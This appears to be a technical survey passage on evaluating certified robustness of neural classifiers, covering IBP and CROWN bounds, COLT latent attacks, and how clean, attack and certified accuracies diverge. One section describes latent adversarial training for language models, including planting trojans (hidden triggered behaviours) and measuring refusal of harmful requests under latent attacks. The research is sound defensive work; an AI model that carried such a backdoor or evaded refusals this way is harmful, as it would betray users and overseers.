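MTL-IBP has no such substitute. IBP certifies too few images, and attack accuracy may favour networks whose robustness nobody can prove, as it would have favoured the PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues over their MTL-IBP network. Complete verification of a small sample doesn't solve the problem either. Verifying 200 images at the average speed for this network would take about 90 minutes per checkpoint, and the margin of error would be almost seven points.

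Mao and colleagues use stochastic weight averaging for methods without a metric for model selection, and name MTL-IBP as an example. Instead of choosing one checkpoint, they average the weights of K of them:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k$$

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints often produces a network that generalises better than a single checkpoint, and it does not require ranking them. However, the result is a new network, so the developer has to measure its accuracies again.

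The held-out images must also be separate from the test set. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and they did the same in their main comparison to keep the results comparable. When they repeated the tuning on CIFAR-10 with a random fifth of the training set as validation data, the trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy were worse in every case. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise. Part of the difference may instead come from training on fewer images, if the networks were not trained on the held-out fifth.

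### Tuning with cheaper verifiers

Choosing hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Kaulen and colleagues trained 300 networks for each method and benchmark. Complete verification of their MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 took 131 hours per network, so verifying 300 at that rate would have taken about four and a half years.

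They instead used a proxy, the share of test images certified by IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN. For each network, they ran IBP on all the test images, then CROWN-IBP on those IBP could not certify, then CROWN on those still uncertified. The resulting share is a lower bound on the certified accuracy that a complete verifier would find.

An optimiser fitted a statistical model to the proxy and clean accuracy results so far, and used it to choose settings likely to improve the trade-off between the two. When the search ended, Kaulen and colleagues kept the networks that no other network beat on both measures. If more than five were left, they grouped those with nearly identical accuracies and picked one at random from each group. They ran complete verification with α,β-CROWN only on the remaining networks, and used the resulting certified accuracies in the final comparison.

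For this purpose, the proxy only needs to rank good networks above poor ones. It seems to have worked well. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the search found SABR networks that beat earlier results by more than one percentage point in both clean and certified accuracy.

The search could still have excluded good networks, because at this radius it was restricted to those with a certified accuracy of at least 40%, and the proxy was the only certified accuracy available during the search. The MTL-IBP network of Mao and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 64.41% under MN-BaB, but only 23.31% after IBP and CROWN-IBP. CROWN would have had to certify almost 17% of the test images in addition to those for the network to qualify. Complete verification of the finalists cannot show how many such networks the search excluded.

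### Why tight bounds can make poor training objectives

In practice, networks trained on tighter bounds often end up with a higher certified error. This is surprising because CROWN often certifies images that IBP cannot. Training on CROWN's bounds would bring the upper bound on the worst-case loss closer to the actual worst-case loss and reduce the penalty for failures that no image can cause.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They trained normally for ten epochs, then raised ε over the next 120. Here, CROWN-IBP means training on its tighter bound without mixing in the IBP bound.

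| Training bound | Training loss at the start | Test error at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.64 | 73.19% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.20 | 75.82% |
| CAP | 0.85 | 73.91% |
| Lee and colleagues | 1.20 | 70.92% |

The test errors appear to be certified errors, since IBP networks misclassify only about half of the unperturbed images at this radius. IBP started with the highest loss but finished with a lower error than CROWN-IBP and CAP, though it beat CAP by less than one point. A low loss under a tight bound early in training therefore did not predict the final result.

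Lee and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. Each training step follows the gradient, which is useful only if the gradient stays roughly accurate over the whole step. They measured how much the loss varied along the gradient direction and how much the gradient changed between steps. IBP's loss varied little throughout training, while the losses of CROWN-IBP and CAP varied much more.

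CROWN's slope rule illustrates the problem. If a neuron's input lies between −1.01 and 1, the rule sets the slope to 0, and the lower bound on the ReLU is 0. A tiny change in the weights may shift these limits to −1 and 1.01, which changes the slope to 1 and lowers the bound to −1. IBP's lower bound is 0 in both cases.

The theory of Lee and colleagues makes this more general. A linear-relaxation method bounds a rival class's lead over the true class by a linear function of the image, g·x′ + b. For the L-infinity norm, its largest value over the perturbation set is

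$$g\cdot x + \varepsilon \lVert g\rVert_1 + b.$$

The vector g depends on the weights, and if g changes abruptly between steps, the gradient of the loss can too. Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the gradient changes, with two terms that depend on how g varies. IBP uses flat lines, so g is zero and both terms vanish. Their method keeps the bounds tight but chooses slopes that make g smoother, and it had the lowest error of the four. This supports their explanation, though it does not rule out others.

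Zhang and colleagues suggest a different cause. They trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. With CAP, the weights of one layer began to shrink slightly once ε reached about 0.2, and the certified error began to climb. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error rose little. They conjecture that tight linear relaxations restrict the weights too severely at large radii. Neither study isolates one cause from the other, so both may operate together.

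Tighter bounds can be the better choice at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Zhang and colleagues trained on the CROWN-IBP bound until the end and reported a certified error of 46.03%, against 55.88% for the IBP network of Gowal and colleagues. Much of this gap comes from the verifier. The 55.88% was computed with IBP, and the exact solver had already reduced it to 49.98%, which leaves a difference of about four points.

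For larger radii, Zhang and colleagues start with the CROWN-IBP bound and move gradually to the IBP bound as ε grows. This provides a tight bound early on, when the IBP bound is so loose that training can become unstable, and the smoother IBP loss later. Kaulen and colleagues tuned this transition automatically and found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, the best certified accuracies came from keeping a large final weight on the CROWN-IBP bound, while at 8/255 that weight had to fall almost to zero.

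## Latent robustness: attacking a hidden layer

A latent attack changes a network's hidden activations instead of the input pixels. If the network is f(x) = g_d(h_d(x)), where h_d is the first d layers and g_d is the rest, the attack changes h_d(x), the output of layer d, and runs only g_d on the result. Latent robustness is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and on which a latent attack fails.

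Measured latent robustness depends on which activations the attack is allowed to try. These could be the activations in a ball around the original one, or those in the relaxed region that COLT searches during training.

### A ball around the activation

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, ran PGD inside such a ball at several layers. To choose the radius at layer d, they attacked the pixels of the test images and measured how far the activations moved:

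$$\varepsilon_d \ \propto\ \underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \lVert h_d(x) - h_d(x_{\text{adv}}) \rVert_\infty$$

The radius has to depend on the network because the scale of a hidden layer is arbitrary. If someone multiplies the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10, every prediction stays the same. But a ball of fixed radius is now ten times smaller relative to the activations, so latent robustness could rise. The rule above adapts to such rescaling, but the experimenter still has to choose the constant of proportionality.

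Kumari and colleagues applied the latent attack to networks trained against PGD on images. On every dataset, the later part of the network was less robust to this attack than the whole network was to the pixel attack. Robustness generally fell with depth and recovered somewhat in the last layers. A likely reason for the lower latent robustness is that the latent attack can move each activation independently in its most damaging direction, while a change to the image moves them together.

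To make use of this weakness, they then trained the PGD-trained networks for one to five more epochs on a weighted sum of the loss under a pixel attack and the loss under a latent attack. They call this latent adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy under a pixel attack after three kinds of extra training, at radius 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | More PGD training | With random noise at the hidden layer | With latent attacks |
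|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.75% | 93.59% | 94.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 46.99% | 53.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 22.44% | 27.03% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54.58% | 54.69% | 60.23% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 18.81% | 22.00% |

Random noise made little difference, so the gain seems to come from choosing damaging directions. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point except on Restricted ImageNet, where it was about two points lower than after more PGD training. The reported gains may be somewhat too high, because the table uses the best-performing layer for each dataset and PGD is the only attack tested.

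### The relaxed region

A ball can leave out activations that permitted images produce. A relaxed region contains all of them, an idea that *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) used to train provably robust networks. COLT, which Balunović and Vechev (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, attacks the activations inside such a region. Xu and colleagues, who built on COLT, write the region at layer d as

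$$C_d(x) = \{\, a_d + A_d\, e \;:\; e \in [-1, 1]^{m_d} \,\}.$$

The vector a_d is the centre. Each of the m_d entries of e is a free number between −1 and 1, so e ranges over a hypercube, and the matrix A_d maps that hypercube into the space of activations. At the input, the centre is the original image, the matrix has ε along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the region is the perturbation set itself. (For pixels close to black or white, the method adjusts both so that no value leaves the range from 0 to 1.)

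A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns a into Wa + b and A into WA. This step adds no looseness. A ReLU does, if the neuron is unstable. Let its input z lie between l < 0 and u > 0. The method replaces the output with a band around a slanted line:

$$y = \lambda z + \mu + \mu\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-u\,l}{2(u-l)}$$

Here e_new is another free number between −1 and 1, so every unstable neuron adds a column to the matrix. The band contains the true output for every z, along with many values that the ReLU never gives. (The formulas printed by Xu and colleagues omit the shift of the centre by μ. Without it, the region would exclude some activations that real inputs produce.)

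A toy margin shows how a region can contain a false failure:

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x + 0.3, \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

Its true minimum is 0.3, so the prediction is robust. Suppose that the hidden layer passes on two numbers, z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = x, and the rest of the network computes z₁ − z₂ + 0.3. The bounds on x are −1 and 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, and the region is

$$z_1 = 0.25 + 0.5\,e_1 + 0.25\,e_2, \qquad z_2 = e_1 .$$

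At e = (1, −1), the activation is (0.5, 1) and the margin is −0.2. No input produces this activation, because z₂ = 1 requires x = 1, which makes the first coordinate ReLU(1) = 1, not 0.5.

An attack finds the point by moving e and clipping it:

$$e \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(e + \alpha\, A_d^{\top}\, \nabla_{z} L,\ -1,\ 1\big), \qquad z' \leftarrow a_d + A_d\, e$$

Multiplying the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations by the transposed matrix gives the gradient with respect to e. Clipping e keeps the point inside the region. Keeping it inside by adjusting the activations directly would be harder, because the region has slanted sides.

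In the toy example, let the loss be minus the margin. Its gradient is (−1, 1) for the activations and (0.5, −0.25) for e. Starting at e = (0, 0), where the margin is 0.55, two steps with α = 1 lead to e = (1, −0.5), where the margin is −0.075. Two more steps reach the corner, where the margin is −0.2.

### How COLT trains a network

COLT uses these attacks to train a network one layer at a time. Each stage works as follows:

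1. Compute the region C_d(x) at layer d for each image in the batch. In the first stage, d is 0 and the region is the perturbation set.
2. Start at a random point in the region and apply the clipped update to find a point with a high loss.
3. Run the remaining layers on that point and update their weights to reduce the loss.
4. At the end of the stage, freeze layer d + 1 and move the region to its output.

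Xu and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 250 neurons and a fully connected output layer. They trained it in four stages of 200 epochs, with eight attack steps of size 0.25 in each stage. In the last stage, the attack searches the activations after the third convolution, and training updates only the two fully connected layers.

The later layers learn to classify the whole region correctly, including its false activations, but the frozen layers can no longer learn to shrink it. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which trains both parts together. Its attack searches an IBP box at the hidden layer, and the training step passes the gradient at the attacked point back to the ends of the box, so the early layers learn to keep the box small where its size causes errors.

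Computing COLT's region exactly takes a lot of memory. After the first convolution, the matrix for one CIFAR-10 image has about 30,000 rows and at least 3,072 columns, or roughly 100 million entries. But finding l and u requires only the sum of the absolute values in each row. Xu and colleagues estimate that sum by multiplying the matrix by random numbers from a Cauchy distribution. For each row, the absolute value of the result has a median equal to the sum, so the median of many draws gives an estimate. The multiplication can run layer by layer without storing the whole matrix.

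If an estimate is too low, the region may leave out activations that permitted images produce. This can be acceptable during training, but a certificate requires bounds that are guaranteed to hold.

### Latent and certified robustness by stage

Xu and colleagues define latent robustness as a share of all n test examples:

$$\text{latent robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\hat y(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ and } \ \hat y_d(z_i') = y_i\,\big]$$

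Here z′ is the activation that the attack returns, and ŷ_d(z′) is the class that the remaining layers predict from it. (Their own formula places the attacked point in the perturbation set of the image, which does not fit an attack on activations.)

They attacked the third ReLU layer, directly after the last convolution, with 150 steps of size 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They ran the test on the weights saved after each stage, for COLT and for their own method, which adds a penalty for unstable class probabilities. They also certified the same weights with their usual pipeline.

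| Stage | COLT, latent | COLT, certified | Gap | Xu and colleagues, latent | Xu and colleagues, certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 40.0% | 7.5 | 58.3% | 54.1% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 54.5% | 48.2% | 6.3 | 60.1% | 57.5% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 3.1 | 62.0% | 60.7% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 62.1% | 59.6% | 2.5 | 64.7% | 62.8% | 1.9 |

Both measures rise at every stage, and they rank the eight sets of weights in the same order except for one of the 28 possible pairs. In that pair, the third stage of Xu and colleagues has a higher certified accuracy than COLT's fourth (60.7% against 59.6%), but its latent robustness is 0.1 points lower.

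Latent robustness is higher than certified accuracy in all eight cases, but it could be lower. The pipeline's final verifier uses binary variables for some unstable neurons, which can exclude false activations that the relaxed region contains, so it may certify an image on which the latent attack succeeds. The gap is the share of test images on which the attack fails but the verifier finds no proof, minus the share that the verifier certifies but the attack succeeds on, so it would stay the same if both groups grew equally.

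The gap between latent robustness and certified accuracy narrows at every stage for COLT, but widens again in the last stage for Xu and colleagues' method. Stages 3 and 4 are the easiest to compare because the layers up to the third convolution are already frozen. The attack searches the same kind of region with the same underlying weights, and only the classifier behind it has changed. Between these stages, COLT's certified accuracy rose by 1.9 points and its latent robustness by 1.3. For Xu and colleagues' method, certified accuracy rose by 2.1 points and latent robustness by 2.7. In stage 4 the network also trains against attacks on the same layer that the test attacks, which may raise latent robustness more than certified accuracy.

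A narrow gap between attack results and proofs does not show that a network is robust. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (Fan and Li, 2020) makes this point and gives a ReLU network with only positive weights as an extreme case. Such weights remove the cancellations that make bounds loose, but they also severely limit what the network can learn.

The table covers one network per method, and reported figures for COLT's certified accuracy differ by a few points. Xu and colleagues give 59.6% in this table but 58.6% in their main comparison. Balunović and Vechev report 60.5% in their published abstract, with a clean accuracy of 78.4%, but 58.1% on their research group's website, with a clean accuracy of 78.8%. These certified accuracies span 2.4 points, about the size of COLT's final gap of 2.5 points, so small differences between gaps should carry little weight.

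### Why latent robustness is not a bound

Latent robustness can be lower than robust accuracy because the relaxed region may contain misclassified points that no image produces. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples* notes that its own method may similarly flag some inputs that are not adversarial.

It can also be higher, because the attack may miss real failures, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

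Suppose 60 of 100 images are robust, and the region contains false failures for 8 of those 60. A perfect search would give a latent robustness of 52%. A search that misses the failures on 5 images would give 57%, and one that misses them on 15 would give 67%.

The test by Xu and colleagues may well have missed some successful attacks. During training, their eight steps of 0.25 can move an entry of e across its whole range, which has width 2. The test's 150 steps of 0.01 would cover only 1.5 if they were signed steps in the same units, so an entry that starts near one end of the range could not reach the other.

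An attack can also miss a failure because it maximises the wrong quantity. The usual cross-entropy loss adds up contributions from all rival classes, but one rival can cause an error by itself. Suppose two rivals both trail the true class by 0.1 at one point, while at another point one rival leads by 0.1 and the other trails by 3. The loss is about 1.03 at the first point and 0.77 at the second, so the attack selects the first, where the prediction is correct. Mao and colleagues designed TAPS to avoid this by running a separate attack for each rival class.

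The two kinds of error can partly cancel. In tests on a small network, the TAPS study compared each method's estimate of the worst-case loss with the actual one. SABR's mean error was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. A latent attack can therefore give a good estimate on networks trained with such an attack, but the estimate isn't a bound and may be much worse on a network trained differently.

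To test whether a latent failure is real, one can look for an image that causes it. Kumari and colleagues first find a damaging activation, then adjust the image's pixels to bring its activations as close to the damaging one as possible, and repeat both steps. If the network misclassifies the resulting image, the failure is real. On MNIST, this attack reduced accuracy to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for PGD with 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than PGD with ten steps.

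Some attacks use hidden layers but change only the input image. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) uses intermediate features to guide changes to the pixels. Every success is an adversarial example, so the result is an ordinary attack accuracy. The paper found that several defences that resisted ordinary PGD failed badly when the attack aimed at an intermediate layer.

### Finding the layer where certification fails

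Latent attacks are more useful for finding out why a verifier cannot certify a robust-looking image. A developer can attack the pixels first and then the relaxed region at each layer in turn. If the attacks on the pixels and the first layer fail but the attack on the second layer succeeds, the second layer's region contains a point that the later layers misclassify. A verifier that starts from this region cannot certify the image, however precisely it treats the rest of the network. It needs a tighter region, which it can get by, for example, splitting unstable neurons in the first two layers.

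If the attacks fail at every layer and the verifier still finds no proof, either its bounds on the later layers are too loose or the attacks missed something.

Applied to a whole test set, the same procedure gives the percentage of images that survive an attack at each layer. Suppose that 68% survive an attack on the pixels, 67% at the first layer, 60% at the second and 48% at the third. If the searches are equally thorough, most of the looseness enters at the second and third layers. Xu and colleagues tested only one layer, so their table cannot show where the looseness enters.

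The profile also provides a check on the attack. If the method computes its bounds exactly, each region contains everything that the previous region can produce. Any failing point at one layer then leads to a failing point at the next, so a perfect search would never find latent robustness rising with depth. If measured latent robustness does rise at the next layer, the attack must have missed failures there. This check doesn't work when the regions are balls, because a ball at one layer need not contain everything the previous ball produces.

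Latent adversarial loss is a less reliable training signal. Fan and Li point out that a smaller loss does not necessarily mean better certified robustness, and that COLT adds several penalties to reduce this problem.

### Latent attacks on language models

Researchers have also applied latent adversarial training to language models. A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, so there is no obvious equivalent of changing each pixel by two brightness levels. Without a defined set of input perturbations, there is no relaxed region to compute at a hidden layer, so the experimenter has to choose a radius there.

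In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained with a range of radii and tried several layers. For language models, they settled on fairly early layers, such as the third of 24 in one text classifier. They also limited the attacked activations to the range seen in the current batch, to keep them out of irrelevant parts of the space. Rescaling the distance to allow for differences between neurons had no clear effect.

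They wanted to make models robust to problems that the developers had not found, such as new attacks and trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). They planted trojans in each model, then trained it further on clean data with latent attacks, ordinary attacks or random latent noise. For the text classifier, which detects descriptions of injuries, the ordinary attacks changed the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the start of the network.

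Training an image classifier with latent attacks improved its trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to new attacks by 68% more than training with pixel attacks did, measured as the area under the trade-off curve. On the text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%, and latent attacks were not better at every point on the curve. In experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, some settings of both latent and ordinary adversarial training made a model more susceptible to its trojan.

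Casper and colleagues judge the finished models by their performance on clean data, on kinds of input attack left out of training, and on the trojans, rather than by latent robustness. They state that they are not defending against an attacker with access to the activations, and they note that real inputs cannot produce every latent state. They see this as an advantage for training, because a latent attack may trigger a failure even if nobody has found a prompt that does.

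A latent robustness score is hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests under a latent attack of radius 5, and 40% at radius 10. Some of the failures may come from activations that no prompt would produce. Rewording a request can also move the activations much further than either radius, so a user may find a prompt that works even where both attacks failed. The 90% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would resist a determined user. The scores can help compare two versions of the same model at the same layer and radius, provided that training has not changed the scale of the activations. Even then, a developer would need attacks with actual prompts to find out whether the difference matters in use.

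## The metrics compared on the same models

An evaluator can compute every metric described so far from one run over the same test images. Suppose that ten images give these results:

| Images | Prediction | Pixel attack | Latent attack | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | fails | fails | proof |
| 6 | correct | fails | fails | no proof |
| 7 | correct | fails | succeeds | no proof |
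| 8 | correct | succeeds | succeeds | no proof |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | not run | not run | not run |

Eight predictions are correct, so clean accuracy is 80%. The pixel attack fails on seven of these images, which gives an attack accuracy of 70%, and the latent attack fails on six, which gives a latent robustness of 60%. The verifier finds five proofs, so certified accuracy and certified error are both 50%. Attack-based verified error is 12.5%, because the pixel attack breaks one of the eight correct predictions. With the latent attack, it would be two out of eight, or 25%. The "verified error" reported for this network could therefore be 12.5%, 25% or 50%.

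Images 1 to 5 are robust and images 8 to 10 are not, so robust accuracy lies between 50% and 70%. The latent attack does not narrow this range, because latent robustness is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Better tools would change the numbers even if the network stayed the same. If a stronger verifier proved image 6 robust, certified accuracy would rise to 60%. If a stronger pixel attack broke image 7, attack accuracy would fall to 60% and attack-based verified error would double to 25%. Together, these results would show that robust accuracy is exactly 60%.

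### A classifier that ignores its input

A classifier that labels every image "cat" is correct on 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes, and no perturbation can change its prediction.

| Metric | Ten-image example | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 10% |
| Attack accuracy | 70% | 10% |
| Latent robustness | 60% | 10% |
| Certified accuracy | 50% | 10% |
| Certified error | 50% | 90% |
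| Attack-based verified error | 12.5% | 0% |

The useless classifier has the best possible attack-based verified error and perfect scores on several related statistics. A verifier certifies 100% of its correct predictions and 100% of its predictions overall, and the gap between its attack accuracy and certified accuracy is zero. Unlike certified accuracy, none of these statistics penalizes wrong answers.

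Such a classifier can also have a high average certified radius under randomised smoothing. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) use a similar example to argue that a certificate alone gives a user no information they can act on.

A constant classifier has low certified accuracy only if no class dominates the test set. If 95% of the medical scans in a test set are healthy, a classifier that always predicts "healthy" has a certified accuracy of 95%. The share of the most common class is therefore a useful baseline. It is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

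### Clean, attack and certified accuracy on real networks

Mao and colleagues measured all three accuracies for eight training methods. The table gives some of their results. EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training than PGD.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | Attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
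| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | EDAC | 99.51% | 95.02% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 98.66% | 94.46% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
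| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

On MNIST at radius 0.1, attacks broke 50 of the 10,000 images for the PGD-trained network. The verifier tried the first ten images for 1,000 seconds each and proved none of them robust. The network's robust accuracy may be close to its attack accuracy, but the verifier provides no evidence for that. For the TAPS network, attacks broke 58 images and the verifier certified all but six of the rest, so its robust accuracy is between 98.52% and 98.58%. Its attack accuracy is 0.39 percentage points lower than the PGD network's.

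Adversarially trained networks are not always this hard to verify. Mangal and colleagues cite a competition in which leading verifiers found either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example in up to 80% of the cases for a small adversarially trained network, taking up to five minutes per case.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the IBP network misclassifies 32.51% of the images without an attack, attacks cause errors on another 11.39%, and the verifier leaves 0.11% undecided. For MTL-IBP, these shares are 21.18%, 11.13% and 3.28%. Attacks cause errors on nearly the same share of images for both networks, so MTL-IBP's higher certified accuracy comes almost entirely from misclassifying fewer images without an attack. Its lead would be larger if the verifier could certify the undecided images.

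Here are the same networks with attack-based verified error, calculated from the test images:

| Network | Attack accuracy | Attack-based verified error | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 72.41% | 18.3% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP | 67.69% | 14.1% | 64.41% |
| IBP | 56.10% | 16.9% | 55.99% |

The PGD network ranks first on attack accuracy and last on attack-based verified error, although both are measured with the same attack. It classifies many more images correctly before the attack, so it can lose a larger share of them and still have the most correct afterwards.

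### When two networks can be ranked

A network is more robust than another at a given radius if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's attack accuracy on the same test set. By this test, MTL-IBP is more robust than IBP, because its certified accuracy of 64.41% is above IBP's attack accuracy of 56.10%. The test does not show that MTL-IBP is more robust than SABR, whose robust accuracy at this radius lies between 63.61% and 65.56%. The PGD network cannot be ranked against either MTL-IBP or SABR, because its robust accuracy could be almost anything up to 72.41%.

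A certified network can also beat an adversarially trained one in this way. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39% for SortNet, an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1. That is above the 35.93% attack accuracy of Mao and colleagues' PGD network but below EDAC's 42.48%, so we can't tell from these figures whether SortNet or EDAC is more robust.

Attack accuracy and certified accuracy can rank two networks differently even when both were trained for certification. On MNIST at 0.3, SABR classifies 16 more images correctly under attack than IBP but has 12 fewer certified. Differences this small could easily change between training runs.

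Melis and colleagues found a larger reversal. They compared AD-CERT, the method behind their student network, with an earlier one called CC-DIST. The AD-CERT student imitates the teacher's class probabilities, while the CC-DIST student imitates its hidden features. With the same teacher and verifier on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they obtained:

| Method | Clean | Attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
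| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% | 3.18% |
| CC-DIST | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% | 10.17% |

CC-DIST leads AD-CERT by 1.6 points in accuracy under attack but trails it by 5.4 points in certified accuracy. Its robust accuracy lies between 59.80% and 69.97%, a range that contains all of AD-CERT's, so either network could be more robust. The settings were chosen for AD-CERT, which may also make the comparison unfair to CC-DIST. CC-DIST's published clean accuracy is 81.55%, and its published certified accuracy is 64.60%, only about half a point below AD-CERT's.

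In another experiment, Melis and colleagues varied the weight of the IBP loss on Tiny ImageNet. As they reduced it, clean accuracy and attack accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell steeply. A developer who tuned this weight by attack accuracy alone would keep lowering it past the point where the verifier stops finding proofs.

Clean accuracy is an equally poor guide to attack accuracy. When a student was trained only to match its teacher's predictions on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, its clean accuracy was 89.89%, slightly above the teacher's 88.67%, but its attack accuracy at 2/255 was 30.72%, against the teacher's 72.41%. At 8/255, the same procedure reduced attack accuracy from 42.48% to 0.52%.

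### Robustness lost through certified training

The attack accuracies of the certified networks raise the question of whether certified training actually makes a network less robust. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial training with four certified training methods: IBP, a faster version of IBP, CROWN-IBP and the convex adversarial polytope (CAP). They attacked all the networks with an extended version of AutoAttack.

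On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, attack accuracy was 62.2% after adversarial training and 57.3% after the best certified training. The gap was larger for L2 perturbations, at about 15 points for a radius of 36/255. Certified training gave higher attack accuracy on MNIST with L-infinity perturbations and slightly higher attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

These results come from attacks, which may miss more adversarial examples on one kind of network than on the other. De Bartolomeis and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment where the attacker could move an image only along a limited number of fixed random directions. They could search each direction almost exhaustively, so they knew the robust accuracy almost exactly. Adversarial training still gave higher robust accuracy than CAP, by up to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 points on artificial data. The loss of robustness is therefore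 real, at least for that method and those perturbations.

The artificial data consisted of points on two spheres, one inside the other, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. The experimenters could change the distance between these classes, which they could not do with photographs. The gap between CAP and adversarial training grew as the spheres came closer together, as the radius of the perturbation set increased, and as the attacker had more directions available, since more directions make it more likely that one of them points towards the other class.

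All three changes also increased the number of unstable neurons during training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that this explains the gap, because relaxations are loose for unstable neurons. The relaxed region may therefore cross the true boundary between the classes, in which case training penalises the network for failures that cannot happen. They acknowledge that they could not test this directly, because changing the number of unstable neurons also changes other things.

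The certified methods in that comparison date from 2018 to 2021. Newer methods have higher accuracies, but at small radii their models are still less accurate under attack than adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP is 4.7 points behind PGD, and the student model of Melis and colleagues is 4.0 points behind its teacher. On MNIST at 0.3, their student is 0.8 points ahead.

The choice of adversarial baseline matters at larger radii. SABR's attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 0.2 points above that of PGD training and 6.4 points below that of EDAC. Mao and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack and the certified ones with PGD plus the attack built into their verifier. They consider the two similar in strength, with the PGD and verifier combination slightly stronger on certified networks, so the 0.2-point difference means little.

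Clean accuracy falls much more than attack accuracy. At 8/255, the clean accuracy of Melis and colleagues' student model is almost 20 points below its teacher's, while its attack accuracy is 5.3 points lower. Someone who expects few attacks may therefore lose more from certified training than they would infer from the robustness figures.

### Images that no network certifies

Certified networks tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified MNIST networks could be verified on each test image at radius 0.3. On 452 of the 10,000 images, none of the six could be verified. Those 452 make up about three quarters of the 605 images on which the TAPS network, which had the highest certified accuracy, was uncertified. All six networks were certified on 9,180 images. If the networks failed independently, one would expect no images on which all six failed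 and 6,816 on which all six were certified.

Some of these images may simply be harder than others. Zhang and Sun go further and argue that the data themselves limit how robust any classifier can be. Their argument starts from the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of inputs and labels:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,1 - \max_k\, p(y = k \mid x)\,\Big]$$

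If a blurred photograph shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, the best possible answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs.

Requiring robustness adds another source of error near the boundary between classes. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those below 0.5 belong to class A and the rest to class B, and ε is 0.05. The labels are certain, so the Bayes error is zero. But every input within 0.05 of the point where a classifier switches from A to B has a neighbour with a different prediction. If the switch is at 0.5, at least 10% of the inputs therefore fail. Moving the switch slightly doesn't reduce this error, and moving it further increases it, so no classifier has a robust accuracy above 90%.

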